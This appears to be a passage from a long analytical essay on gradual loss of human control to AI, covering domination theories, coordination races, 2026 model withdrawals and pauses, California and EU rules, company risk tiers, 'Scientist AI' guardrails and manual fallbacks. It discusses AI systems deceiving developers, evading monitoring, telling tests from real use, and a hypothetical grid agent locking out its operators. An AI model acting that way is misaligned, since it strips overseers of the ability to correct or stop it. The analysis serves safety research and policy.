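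The example shows that freedom from domination is not the only thing worth wanting. It is less helpful to people deciding whether to build such a system, because Luck stipulates that the AI interferes for the right reasons. They would have to judge this in advance and could not correct a mistake. The comparison with parents has a similar weakness, since children grow up and courts can remove them from cruel homes. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator. He and Sparrow both think it would dominate people, but they disagree about how much that would matter.

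### Who dominates when an algorithm decides

*Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2024) argues that AI systems already used in health care, finance, the courts and public administration dominate citizens. People depend on these services to exercise their basic liberties. For example, someone who is wrongly refused medical care may be unable to look for a job. The systems are also hard to challenge because often nobody can say exactly how they reached a decision.

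Maas does not think explanations would be enough, because a dictator could explain every decree in detail and still ignore what people need. Citizens would need legal rights to take part in decisions about how these systems are built and used, and those rights would have to be strong enough that developers could not disregard them.

Maas describes the dominating side as AI systems "including their developers and deployers". This treats a tool and the people who use it as one party. On Pettit's account, a model that scores applications for benefits is not a dominator if it doesn't represent the fact that it can turn anyone away. The agency that uses it may be a dominator, if officials can change the passing score whenever they like. Maas traces the problem to gaps in the law, so Hasan might say that the law dominates. The proposed remedy works on either view, because it would change the law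 to limit what developers and agencies can do.

In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2023) study ride-hailing and food delivery, where a company's software can assign each job and set its route, deadline and pay. They argue that the company's owners and managers dominate the couriers, even though the software can look like the boss to a courier. The algorithm, in their view, helps to sustain the arrangement that lets the owners and managers dominate.

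Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, gives a general reason to look for the people behind the software. He holds that a person's relations with a bot have so far been reducible to relations with the people who design or deploy it, though generative AI may eventually change this. The reduction is harder to defend for AI agents that choose their own means over many hours than for delivery software, because the people who deployed the agents may not know what the agents are doing.

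One way to decide such cases is to ask who could change the rule. Suppose a delivery company's software gives fewer shifts to couriers who miss a 20-minute target. If the chief executive could raise the target to 25 minutes and chooses not to, she has power over the couriers, even if she has never thought about them. If the change would drive the company out of business because every rival promises 20 minutes, the constraint comes from the market. Lukes would want evidence that the company would fail, since its customers might be willing to wait.

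### What a definition can settle

The invented city with the automated grid shows how much these theories can differ when applied to the same facts. None of the writers discusses such a case, but their accounts suggest the following answers.

| Account | Who or what has power over the residents |
|---|---|
| Pettit | The supplier, if it knows that it could withdraw the system at will |
| Gädeke | No particular agent, though some residents suffer systemic domination if accepted rules give them a lower standing than others |
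| Hasan | The law, if it gives residents no standing to challenge how the grid is run |
| Roberts's Marx | The market, if a utility that brought back human dispatchers would go bankrupt |
| Lukes | Officials who could restore manual control and fail to do so |
| Hayward | The arrangement itself, if it restricts some residents much more than others and people could change it |

The choice between these answers affects whom residents can blame, whether they have a complaint when nobody is to blame, and what would set them free. If the supplier is the dominator, a contract that stops it from withdrawing the system might be enough. If the problem is that residents have no say in how the grid is run, that problem would remain even under a supplier they could trust completely. A definition can also decide a court case. Hayward notes that US courts once accepted a pattern of discriminatory effects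 as grounds for a remedy, but later required proof that officials had intended to discriminate.

The choice has no bearing on how likely the city is to lose control or how long the loss would last. Every row of the table is compatible with the same number of retired dispatchers and the same few expensive years of retraining. Pettit himself treats the probability that someone will interfere with you as one reason for concern and their ability to do so at will as another, which remains even if they almost certainly won't. A sceptic could therefore be right about what "domination" means and still be wrong about what will happen. Sparrow could likewise be right that a friendly superintelligence would be our master, even if nobody ever builds one. Whether the city regains control depends on its residents noticing the loss while someone still remembers how to run the grid.

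## Would people notice the loss of control and reverse it?

The strongest objection to the structural view is that people should be able to correct harm by trial and error if it builds up slowly and nobody is working to prevent a remedy. They have corrected many kinds of pollution this way. Unlike people who face a hostile superintelligence, the residents of the invented city have no opponent trying to stop them. A forecasting system with no aims won't hide its mistakes, lie to an inspector or prepare for attempts to replace it, and neither will a market.

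There are good precedents for people noticing a problem like this and acting to reverse it. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. Some manufacturers had fought restrictions, but the chemicals themselves could not act to evade the treaty.

However, a process can resist correction even if nobody plans for it to. An antibiotic kills the bacteria it works on and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, so the drug gradually stops working. A rule that limits AI could fail similarly. Firms that found a way round it would keep their cost advantage and grow, while firms that obeyed it would shrink. After some years, most of the surviving firms would be good at avoiding the rule. Regulators could improve the rule, but they would have to keep improving it faster than firms adapt.

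Even if people notice that they have lost control, they can take it back only if they want to, still have the means, and can act together. Climate scientists have warned about greenhouse gases for decades and nearly every government accepts the warning, yet global emissions have risen for most of that time.

### Conflict and backlash

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He objects that two of them, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes the risk worse. For example, Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) mentions citizens who resist surveillance only as a reason for governments to watch them more closely.

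Jedlička also expects workers who lose their jobs to organise, voters to demand limits, and people who feel that a system is restricting them to push back. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He imagines a conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost work or freedom because of it. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, which makes a uniform global loss of control less likely.

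A backlash against advanced AI could even begin before the technology exists. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI change society enough to redirect AI's development. Predicting that people will lose control could then help prevent it.

This is a fair criticism of the scenarios, but conflict does not always lead to correction. Parliament made breaking certain textile machines punishable by death, the army put down the Luddites, and the industry went on mechanising. The farm labourers did better for a while, since many farmers were slow to bring threshing machines back. Hollywood screenwriters did better still in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on the use of AI. The studios still needed people to write scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of leverage. Backlash is therefore most likely to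 succeed early, when the harm may still be too small to provoke much of it.

Jedlička recognises some of these limits. He notes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and he warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often corrected their mistakes, but that does not guarantee the same luck with machines more intelligent than people. He accepts that people could lose control permanently. His argument gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but much less reason to expect people to win the conflicts that interrupted it.

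### Whether good advice would be enough

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is more optimistic, provided that developers learn to build AI systems that do what their users want. In online discussions of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he argued that people would ask such systems for advice. Before a company handed its decisions to AI, for example, its shareholders could ask their AI systems how this would affect them. If the honest answer was that they would lose control of the company, they would vote for something else.

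Greenblatt's argument only requires shareholders, board members and ministers to want to keep their own power, not to care about humanity. The leaders Davidson describes would need to agree to stop competing, but Greenblatt thinks self-interest would mostly be enough without any agreement. If a few organisations escaped human control anyway, everyone else's advisers would notice, and courts could deal with those organisations.

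He concedes that problems people can solve only by coordinating might be different, and that some people might seize power by corrupting the advice others receive. He also doesn't think the typical person should find his argument reassuring, because it aims to show only that some people would keep control.

One reply was that political leaders already choose bad advisers, even when better ones are available. This worry is reasonable, though leaders may listen more carefully when their own position is at stake. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a reply that applies even if everyone listens to good advice. He argued that AI representatives that serve people perfectly might still fail to solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

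His example is a group of small states in an arms race, each with a very capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. But they might compete to make threats they could not withdraw, or the weaker ones might reject a complicated power-sharing agreement because they feared that it would eventually leave them with no power.

Suppose two rival countries must each choose whether to keep people in command of their armed forces or hand command to AI, which decides faster. In this invented table, the first number in each cell is the result's value to country A, and the second is its value to country B.

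| | B keeps people in command | B hands command to AI |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in command | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A hands command to AI | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps people in command, A gets 4 by handing over control and 3 by keeping people in command too. If B hands over control, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by keeping people in command. A therefore does better by handing over control whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both hand over control and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had kept people in command.

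An honest adviser would warn A that it was about to lose control of its army. But the adviser would still have to recommend handing over control, because holding back alone would be worse even if A understood the danger better.

An enforceable agreement could change them. A penalty of more than 1 for handing over would make it better for each country to keep people in command, whatever the other did. If no one could impose a penalty, the countries might still be able to deter each other. Suppose that they make this choice every year, and that each keeps people in command until it catches the other cheating, then hands over for good. Let *d* be how much a country values next year's result relative to this year's, and *k* the number of years it takes to catch a cheat. A cheat gets 4 a year for *k* years and 1 a year afterwards, instead of 3 every year. Keeping the agreement is at least as good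 as cheating if

*d*^*k* ≥ 1/3

If the countries catch cheats within a year, each needs to value next year's result only a third as much as this year's. If catching them takes five years, each must value next year's result at least 80% as much. The threat of punishment also works only if the victim can still carry it out, and a country that had already lost a war to an AI-led army could not.

Duvenaud is not certain he is right. He thinks the main question is whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. AI could help inspectors catch cheating sooner, but it could also help cheats hide it for longer. Inspectors may find it harder to tell who commands an army than to count its missiles, because a headquarters can look much the same whether a general or a computer makes the decisions.

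People in the AI industry have already noticed the danger of losing control and want to act, but they do not think any one company can do enough. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow down together. The statement is good evidence that awareness alone may not stop a race, though it is not evidence that governments will refuse to help.

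Greenblatt's best answer is that the table exaggerates the disadvantage of staying in charge. People could let AI do nearly all the work and keep only the final say over its purpose. An AI system that served them could gather resources just as effectively as one that served nobody, and would need only a tiny share of those resources to keep people alive. If so, neither country would gain much by giving up the final say. But commanders may have to make some important decisions too quickly to consult anyone.

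The answer also depends on having AI that reliably serves people. Greenblatt gives a rough example of what happens if developers need extra time to build it. A careful company is racing a reckless one and is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, so it has an even chance of winning. If it pauses for a month to work on alignment, it wins only if it was more than a month ahead, which is a one in three chance. If that work is as likely to fail as to succeed, the company has a one in six chance of winning with AI it can control.

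Greenblatt would call this a failure of alignment rather than gradual disempowerment. That seems to describe what finally goes wrong, but competition is the reason the month is so hard to spare.

### How kings lost their power

Kulveit used the British monarchy to illustrate how someone can keep formal power while losing real power. A critic replied that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649, James II lost the throne in 1688 after another conflict with Parliament, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in 1793. The critic argued that later British monarchs gave way peacefully because they knew what had happened to those who resisted. The critic concluded that the closest parallel would be AI systems taking over some countries by force and others then surrendering to avoid the same fate.

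This is a good objection to using kings as an example of unnoticed decline, but it does not show that people who notice a decline can reverse it. Charles I understood the threat, had every reason to resist it and raised an army, but he still lost. Some of the later decline was also quiet. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament since Queen Anne in 1708. Parliament never abolished the power to refuse, but a king who tried to use it now would probably fail.

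In both periods, kings lost power to other people, who wanted it and organised to get it. The history therefore provides little evidence about whether a process without an agent could keep people out of power.

The critic also pointed out that writers such as Voltaire persuaded some kings and aristocrats to give up power. AI systems that wrote most of what people read could similarly persuade them to hand over power, and people who had been persuaded would not try to take it back. The critic thought this danger was real but hoped that people could compete. If a small amount of money is enough to make writing about as engaging as it can be, groups that favour human control could hold an audience with 1% of the funding. That may be true of entertainment, but it is less clear for private advice from an AI system that people trust.

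### Withdrawals and delays in 2026

People have recently stopped or delayed several leading AI systems. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control order, and Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (The Express Tribune, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

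The withdrawal shows that a government can take a leading model away from its users within days when one company controls access to it. Withdrawing a model that anyone could download would be much harder. The withdrawal is also little evidence of how easily people could stop using AI they depend on, because it lasted less than three weeks and customers could use older models or a competitor's in the meantime. A hospital that gave up AI scheduling altogether would need to find people who could do the work.

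Reuters reported that in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is a clearer case of people noticing a problem and acting on it, since OpenAI gave up a release it wanted while its competitors were still selling their own models. But OpenAI kept competing, and released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

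Anthropic's delay was meant to slow the race itself. In September its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects including alignment.

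StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage that calls this delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the assumptions in Greenblatt's example, stopping completely for six weeks would reduce the chance of winning from 50% to 25%. But Anthropic continued its research and can use what it learns when training begins.

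Two analyses used models by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much time such measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) covers the training delay and a "waiting period", during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying one of 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

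| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

The waiting periods gain little time because researchers keep using the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind the new one. The estimates come from modelling a process that nobody has yet observed, and Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Even so, they show that a visible sacrifice, such as a six-week wait, can easily slow overall progress by only a few days.

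Because the effect was small, the delay is also weaker evidence that companies will restrain themselves under competition. If it slowed Anthropic's progress by only a few days, the company gave up less than six weeks of its lead, though a later release could still cost it sales. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

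Outsiders cannot easily check such a delay either. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between two stages of training. Another thought an employee would probably expose a false claim. That offers some protection, but an international agreement would need a more dependable check than a competitor's employees being willing to speak up.

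In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX still responded favourably, as we would expect if the companies were in the position shown in the payoff table, where each would accept a limit that also applied to the other. A US law could impose such a limit on American companies. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress, and that the US lead over China is far shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to cooperate.

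The events of 2026 therefore support the sceptic's expectation that people will intervene, at least while they can. They do not test whether people can remove AI from work they no longer know how to do. In each case, one government or company could also decide alone, without having to persuade a rival to act at the same time.

### Whether the result would be a catastrophe

If people failed to reverse a loss of control, the outcome could range from collapse to a comfortable life in which people have little influence. Kasirzadeh describes a route to collapse that does not require a superintelligence. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until another event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the more familiar "decisive" hypothesis, in which a single abrupt event causes the collapse.

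Her scenario is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens ever more closely. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Society might survive any of these problems alone, but each makes the others harder to handle. For example, a government that nobody trusts will struggle to organise help after a power cut.

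People could repair most of the damage from every disruption and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose that society starts with 100 units of resilience, each disruption removes 10, and people restore 8 before the next one. Society could absorb a shock of 35 units at the start, but after 35 disruptions and repairs it would have only 30 units left, too few to absorb the same shock. People who looked at each disruption separately would see only that they had repaired most of the damage. If they restored all 10 units each time, resilience would return to 100 after every repair.

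Jedlička and Kasirzadeh disagree mainly about whether repair would keep up with the damage. Kasirzadeh does not assume that people do nothing, since her diagram of the process allows for temporary recoveries. The hardest step to defend is the last one, that survivors could not rebuild. Societies have recovered from disasters as severe as the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population. Kasirzadeh would need to explain why this time would be different, and the scenario's list of problems is not enough to show that.

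*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis published in October 2026, treats recovery as a separate question. It distinguishes human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and argues that evidence of serious harm is not enough to establish any of them. It defines people as having meaningful agency if they can use their institutions to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI, even if they do not supervise everything AI does.

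Dependence and temporary delegation therefore do not count as permanent disempowerment. A long delay in recovering does not count either, unless there is reason to think recovery will remain impossible. The invented city has not permanently lost control, because it could relearn how to run its grid. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models also shows that the US government could still realistically intervene in June 2026.

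The distinction matters when researchers add up the risks. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of an AI-related disaster on the scale of civilisation, and a 10% chance that such a disaster would end in extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Disasters then add 1% to the total risk. If there is also a 2% chance that people permanently lose their agency without any such disaster, the total is 3%, and researchers who considered only disasters would miss two thirds of it.

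Permanence is a sensible test of whether an existential catastrophe has happened, but people who waited for proof of it before acting would be too late to recover.

Some people doubt that a loss of human power must be bad, even if it is permanent. In a forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett argued that a gradual and peaceful decline could be good from an impartial point of view. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, but many of them did not become worse off, and most other people benefited. Barnett thinks people and AI systems with different goals could similarly gain from trade. The interests of AI systems may also matter morally, and if they do, it would be a mistake to judge the outcome only by how much power humans kept.

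Ian Turner asked what people could offer in trade if machines did nearly every job better. Barnett answered that they could own land, companies and other investments, as retired people do now. He said the law would protect them, as it now protects individuals who are far weaker than everyone else combined.

Turner replied that chimpanzees could never have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. He also suspected that AI systems would earn higher returns on their investments than people and eventually own almost everything. Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while AI systems' wealth grows by 15%. AI systems would own more than half after about 51 years. By then people would be twelve times richer, so they could still live well with less power, unless the prices of things they needed, such as land, had risen faster than their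 wealth. People could also avoid falling behind if, as Davidson expects, AI systems invested for them.

Turner's doubt about the law is more serious. People uphold laws that protect weaker individuals partly because they may need the same protection themselves. AI systems that owned property might have a similar reason to respect human property, since ignoring one owner's rights could threaten every other owner's. But that reason would disappear if AI systems could write rules that protected only themselves. Barnett shows that people could lose power without becoming poor or miserable, but not that they would be safe once they could no longer enforce or change the laws protecting them.

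## What the dispute changes in safety tests, laws and system design

Most current rules for advanced AI concern how a model behaves, such as whether it can deceive its developer, evade control or help someone build a weapon. Testing for these behaviours makes sense if the main danger is a model that seeks power, but it would reveal little about a forecasting system that has no goals and that a city can no longer do without.

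### A distinction that moved to a footnote

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must have dangerous capabilities, a propensity to use them, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The environment matters more if the system works with something critical, such as an energy grid, or has wide access and permissions.

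The forecaster in the invented city is used in a critical environment but doesn't meet the other two conditions, because it could not evade an inspector and has no tendency to try. The city's situation therefore doesn't count as loss of control, however expensive it would be to run the grid by hand again.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguished active loss of control from passive loss, in which people delegate more than they can properly oversee. It noted that researchers had paid most attention to active, unintended loss. The 2026 edition gives passive loss less room. It keeps the distinction only in a footnote, which limits the chapter to active loss and refers readers to a separate section on human autonomy that partly discusses similar scenarios.

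That section is mostly about individuals. It covers critical thinking, deference to automated advice and emotional dependence on chatbots, including OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened attachment. Bengio and colleagues mention that weaker decision-making could make it harder for people to oversee AI in critical sectors, but they call broader effects on society highly speculative, which is fair given the evidence. But an institution can lose control without any harm to the minds of the people in it. If the city's dispatchers retired with their critical thinking intact, the city would still be unable to run its grid.

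*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which draws on methods from safety engineering, collects researchers' distinctions between active and passive, intended and unintended, and sudden and gradual loss of control. Laws differ in how far they cover loss of control that is passive, unintended and gradual.

### Whether the law covers slow harm

California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models whose developers used more than 10^26 computing operations to train them. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

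- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a medical model's bad advice causes one extra death a year at each of 200 hospitals. That is 200 deaths a year, but no single incident kills more than 50 people. A blackout that killed 60 people might not qualify either if the model had only made a bad forecast, because that is not one of the three things on the list.

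SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that causes even one death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define loss of control, and Stix and colleagues found no common definition to use instead. A regulator might try to include passive loss, but dependence that had not yet injured anyone would still fall outside the law. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update three of the law's definitions, but "catastrophic risk" is not among the three.

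A narrow definition makes sense because a developer can test whether a model helps with weapons, but can't easily tell how much its product will contribute to a society's dependence on AI over twenty years. A law that counted all these contributions might treat any popular product as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion of risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" is more worrying for people who think the danger comes from human intent, because a government that wanted to use AI to gather power might first change the law to allow it.

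The European Union's rules are broader. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in an online edition of the *Code of Practice* (2025), defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not require a single incident or a minimum number of deaths.

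The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also lists examples that companies must draw on when they identify risks. These include risks to critical infrastructure, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power. Speed can contribute to a systemic risk but is not essential, so slow harm can count as one too. Companies must also consider how many people use a model and how much human oversight it has.

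However, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that there are only four risks companies must always assess: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The entry on loss of control covers control over a model, and most of the causes it lists are traits of models, such as deception and power-seeking. Companies have to look for other risks too, but whether they examine dependence will be largely up to them. The code also requires a report within two days if a model causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A gradual handover of a power grid would not trigger this requirement as long as the power supply continued without disruption.

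### What company frameworks count

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework for complying with both sets of rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the EU's four specified risks and includes California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident in its definition of severe harm. For loss of control, it sorts models into three tiers:

| Tier | Autonomy | Deception |
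|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but less well than experts | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably evade detection in many kinds of test |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

A model moves up these tiers by becoming more capable or more deceptive, but not because a thousand hospitals have become unable to work without it. OpenAI describes all the tiers except those for self-improving AI as exploratory, so it may add other measures.

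OpenAI bases its approach on an older document, the Preparedness Framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework covers a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Slow harm can meet the last condition once it is irreversible. But dependence usually starts out reversible, so by the time it qualified, the easiest opportunities to prevent it would have passed.

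Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" more widely. It uses the term in its plain meaning, gives "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as an example, and does not require a single incident. Its capability thresholds are narrower and concern weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. The threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily, but the harm it describes is sabotage, and reliance matters only because it gives a misaligned system the opportunity.

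The policy does address human intent. Once AI can automate research, it recommends that developers prevent even their own chief executives from bypassing the rules for using their models. This would make a coup by an AI company's leaders harder. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following such recommendations if its competitors don't.

An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic replaced this commitment, reasoning that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Whether or not the reasoning is sound, the prospect of competition was enough to weaken a safety commitment, as people who hold the structural view would expect.

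### A capable system without goals

Some researchers want to build AI without agency instead of testing agents for safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. It would have an agent's intelligence but no goals of its own and very limited means of acting.

It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Because it would keep several theories in mind, it could express how uncertain it was. Suppose a city asks whether closing a substation for repairs would cause a blackout. One theory, with a 90% probability, implies that it would not. Another, with a 10% probability, implies an even chance. The answer is

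0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

or 5%. A system that used only its favourite theory would answer zero.

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit set by people. With a limit of 1%, the software would stop an agent from closing the substation.

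Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. In February 2026, he and colleagues still described non-agentic AI as a direction for research and suggested using it as an extra layer of oversight alongside less reliable guardrails.

The proposal is mainly an answer to the view that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power, since a system with no goals would have no such reason. If it worked, it would also make the sceptic's premise true by design. But training sometimes produces goals that developers did not intend, as the experiments with o3 suggest, so developers would have to check that this system had none. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out each answer. Companies that sell agents would have a commercial reason to do this.

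Scientist AI does much less about dependence. The forecaster in the invented city already has no goals. If Scientist AI replaced it, the forecasts would be better and the city would have even less reason to keep its dispatchers. But the council could ask Scientist AI whether anyone would still be able to run the grid by hand in ten years. An honest answer would be valuable if the council asked in time and was willing to act on it.

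A guardrail that checks one action at a time could also miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose an AI manager proposes retiring 40 dispatchers one by one, and each retirement independently adds a 0.2% chance of a serious blackout. Each one passes the 1% limit, but together they add about an 8% chance. The guardrail would catch this only if its designers had it assess the whole series.

Scientist AI also wouldn't stop a few people from using AI to gather power. Whoever controlled it could ask how to win a war or which officials were likely to resist a coup. The guardrail might block such questions, but the same people might be able to change its limit.

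### Keeping the ability to do without AI

People who worry about structural risks and dependence on AI usually want to change the institutions around an AI system. The most direct remedy is a manual fallback that people regularly test. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. The electricity companies restored it within hours, partly by sending workers to operate substations by hand, which was possible because the equipment still had manual controls and the workers knew how to use them.

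Keeping a human fallback is expensive, and it looks more wasteful as the AI improves. Suppose the invented city pays $2 million a year to keep 20 dispatchers in practice, and that they would reduce the cost of a major failure from $300 million to $50 million. If such failures happen once in 50 years on average, the dispatchers save $5 million a year. If better AI makes failures ten times rarer, they save only $0.5 million a year, and a finance director would want to let them go. This calculation leaves out their other benefit, which is letting the city reject a bad contract.

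The fallback people expect may also be impossible, because no human team could keep up with the invented city's grid. The city would need a simpler way to operate, perhaps disconnecting car chargers and supplying only homes and essential services.

Having several suppliers makes it easier to leave any one of them, but the city would have to pay for more than one system and keep its equipment compatible with each. The protection also depends on the systems failing for different reasons. If two systems each fail on 1% of days and the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If half of each system's failures come from an AI model they share, both fail on about one day in 200. The city would also still depend on AI. Having several suppliers may strengthen the competition that structural theorists worry about, because each can win business by offering to automate more.

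Another remedy is a right to contest decisions. EU data protection law already lets people demand human review of certain important decisions that a computer made alone. This helps someone who has been refused a loan, but it takes staff time, and the reviewer may defer to the computer. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. Individual complaints also work poorly for a power grid, because the loss of dispatchers doesn't wrong any one resident. Residents would need a collective right, such as the power to force a public review of the order in which districts lose electricity.

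Governments could also limit what institutions may delegate. A law could require people to set the rules for the grid in advance, including who loses power first in a shortage, and let the AI apply them. This would make more sense than requiring a person to approve every instruction. If the AI issued one every five seconds, an operator would have to approve 5,760 in an eight-hour shift and would soon stop reading them. Even with a well-chosen limit, AI might make some of the decisions reserved for people better or faster than they would. Like other limits on automation, the limit would also need to apply to competitors.

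### What to measure in the invented city

Suppose the city replaces its forecaster with an AI agent that runs the grid. An evaluator would look for different things under each of the four views:

| View | What to measure | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| No drive means no domination | Whether the agent takes control when this doesn't help its task | It locks operators out for no practical benefit |
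| Power is useful for almost any goal | Whether it takes control when this does help its task | It locks operators out to prevent an interruption |
| Structure is enough | What the city would lose by overruling the agent | Overruling it would drive employers to other cities |
| The intent comes from people | Who can change the agent's settings, and who would know | One person can secretly cut off a district |

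The first two measurements could come from one experiment. In a simulation, the evaluator would give the agent a way to lock out its operators and vary whether doing so would help it keep the grid stable. An agent with a drive to dominate should tend to lock them out whether or not it helped, while one that wanted power only as a means should do so only when it helped. If the agent never locked them out, that would be some evidence of safety, but it might behave differently on the real grid, because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

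The dependence version of the structural view needs a further measurement, the time it takes to restore manual control. These invented results show why tests of the model can't replace it:

| Year | Runs in which the agent locked operators out | Time to restore manual control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 1,000 | 2 hours |
| 4 | 0 of 1,000 | 10 hours |
| 8 | 0 of 1,000 | 3 days |

Suppose the city's hospitals have enough generator fuel for two days. Sometime between years 4 and 8, a failure of the agent became a threat to patients' lives, although the agent had not changed. An evaluator who tested only the agent would have given it the same perfect score every time.

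A developer can test an agent before selling it, but only the city can run the drill, and only once the agent is in use. SB 53 places its duties on developers, so it would not require such drills even if the agent used a model large enough for the law to cover. An electricity regulator could require them, much as building rules require fire drills. The drills would have to be at least partly unannounced, because otherwise the utility could pass by bringing back a few retired dispatchers for the day.

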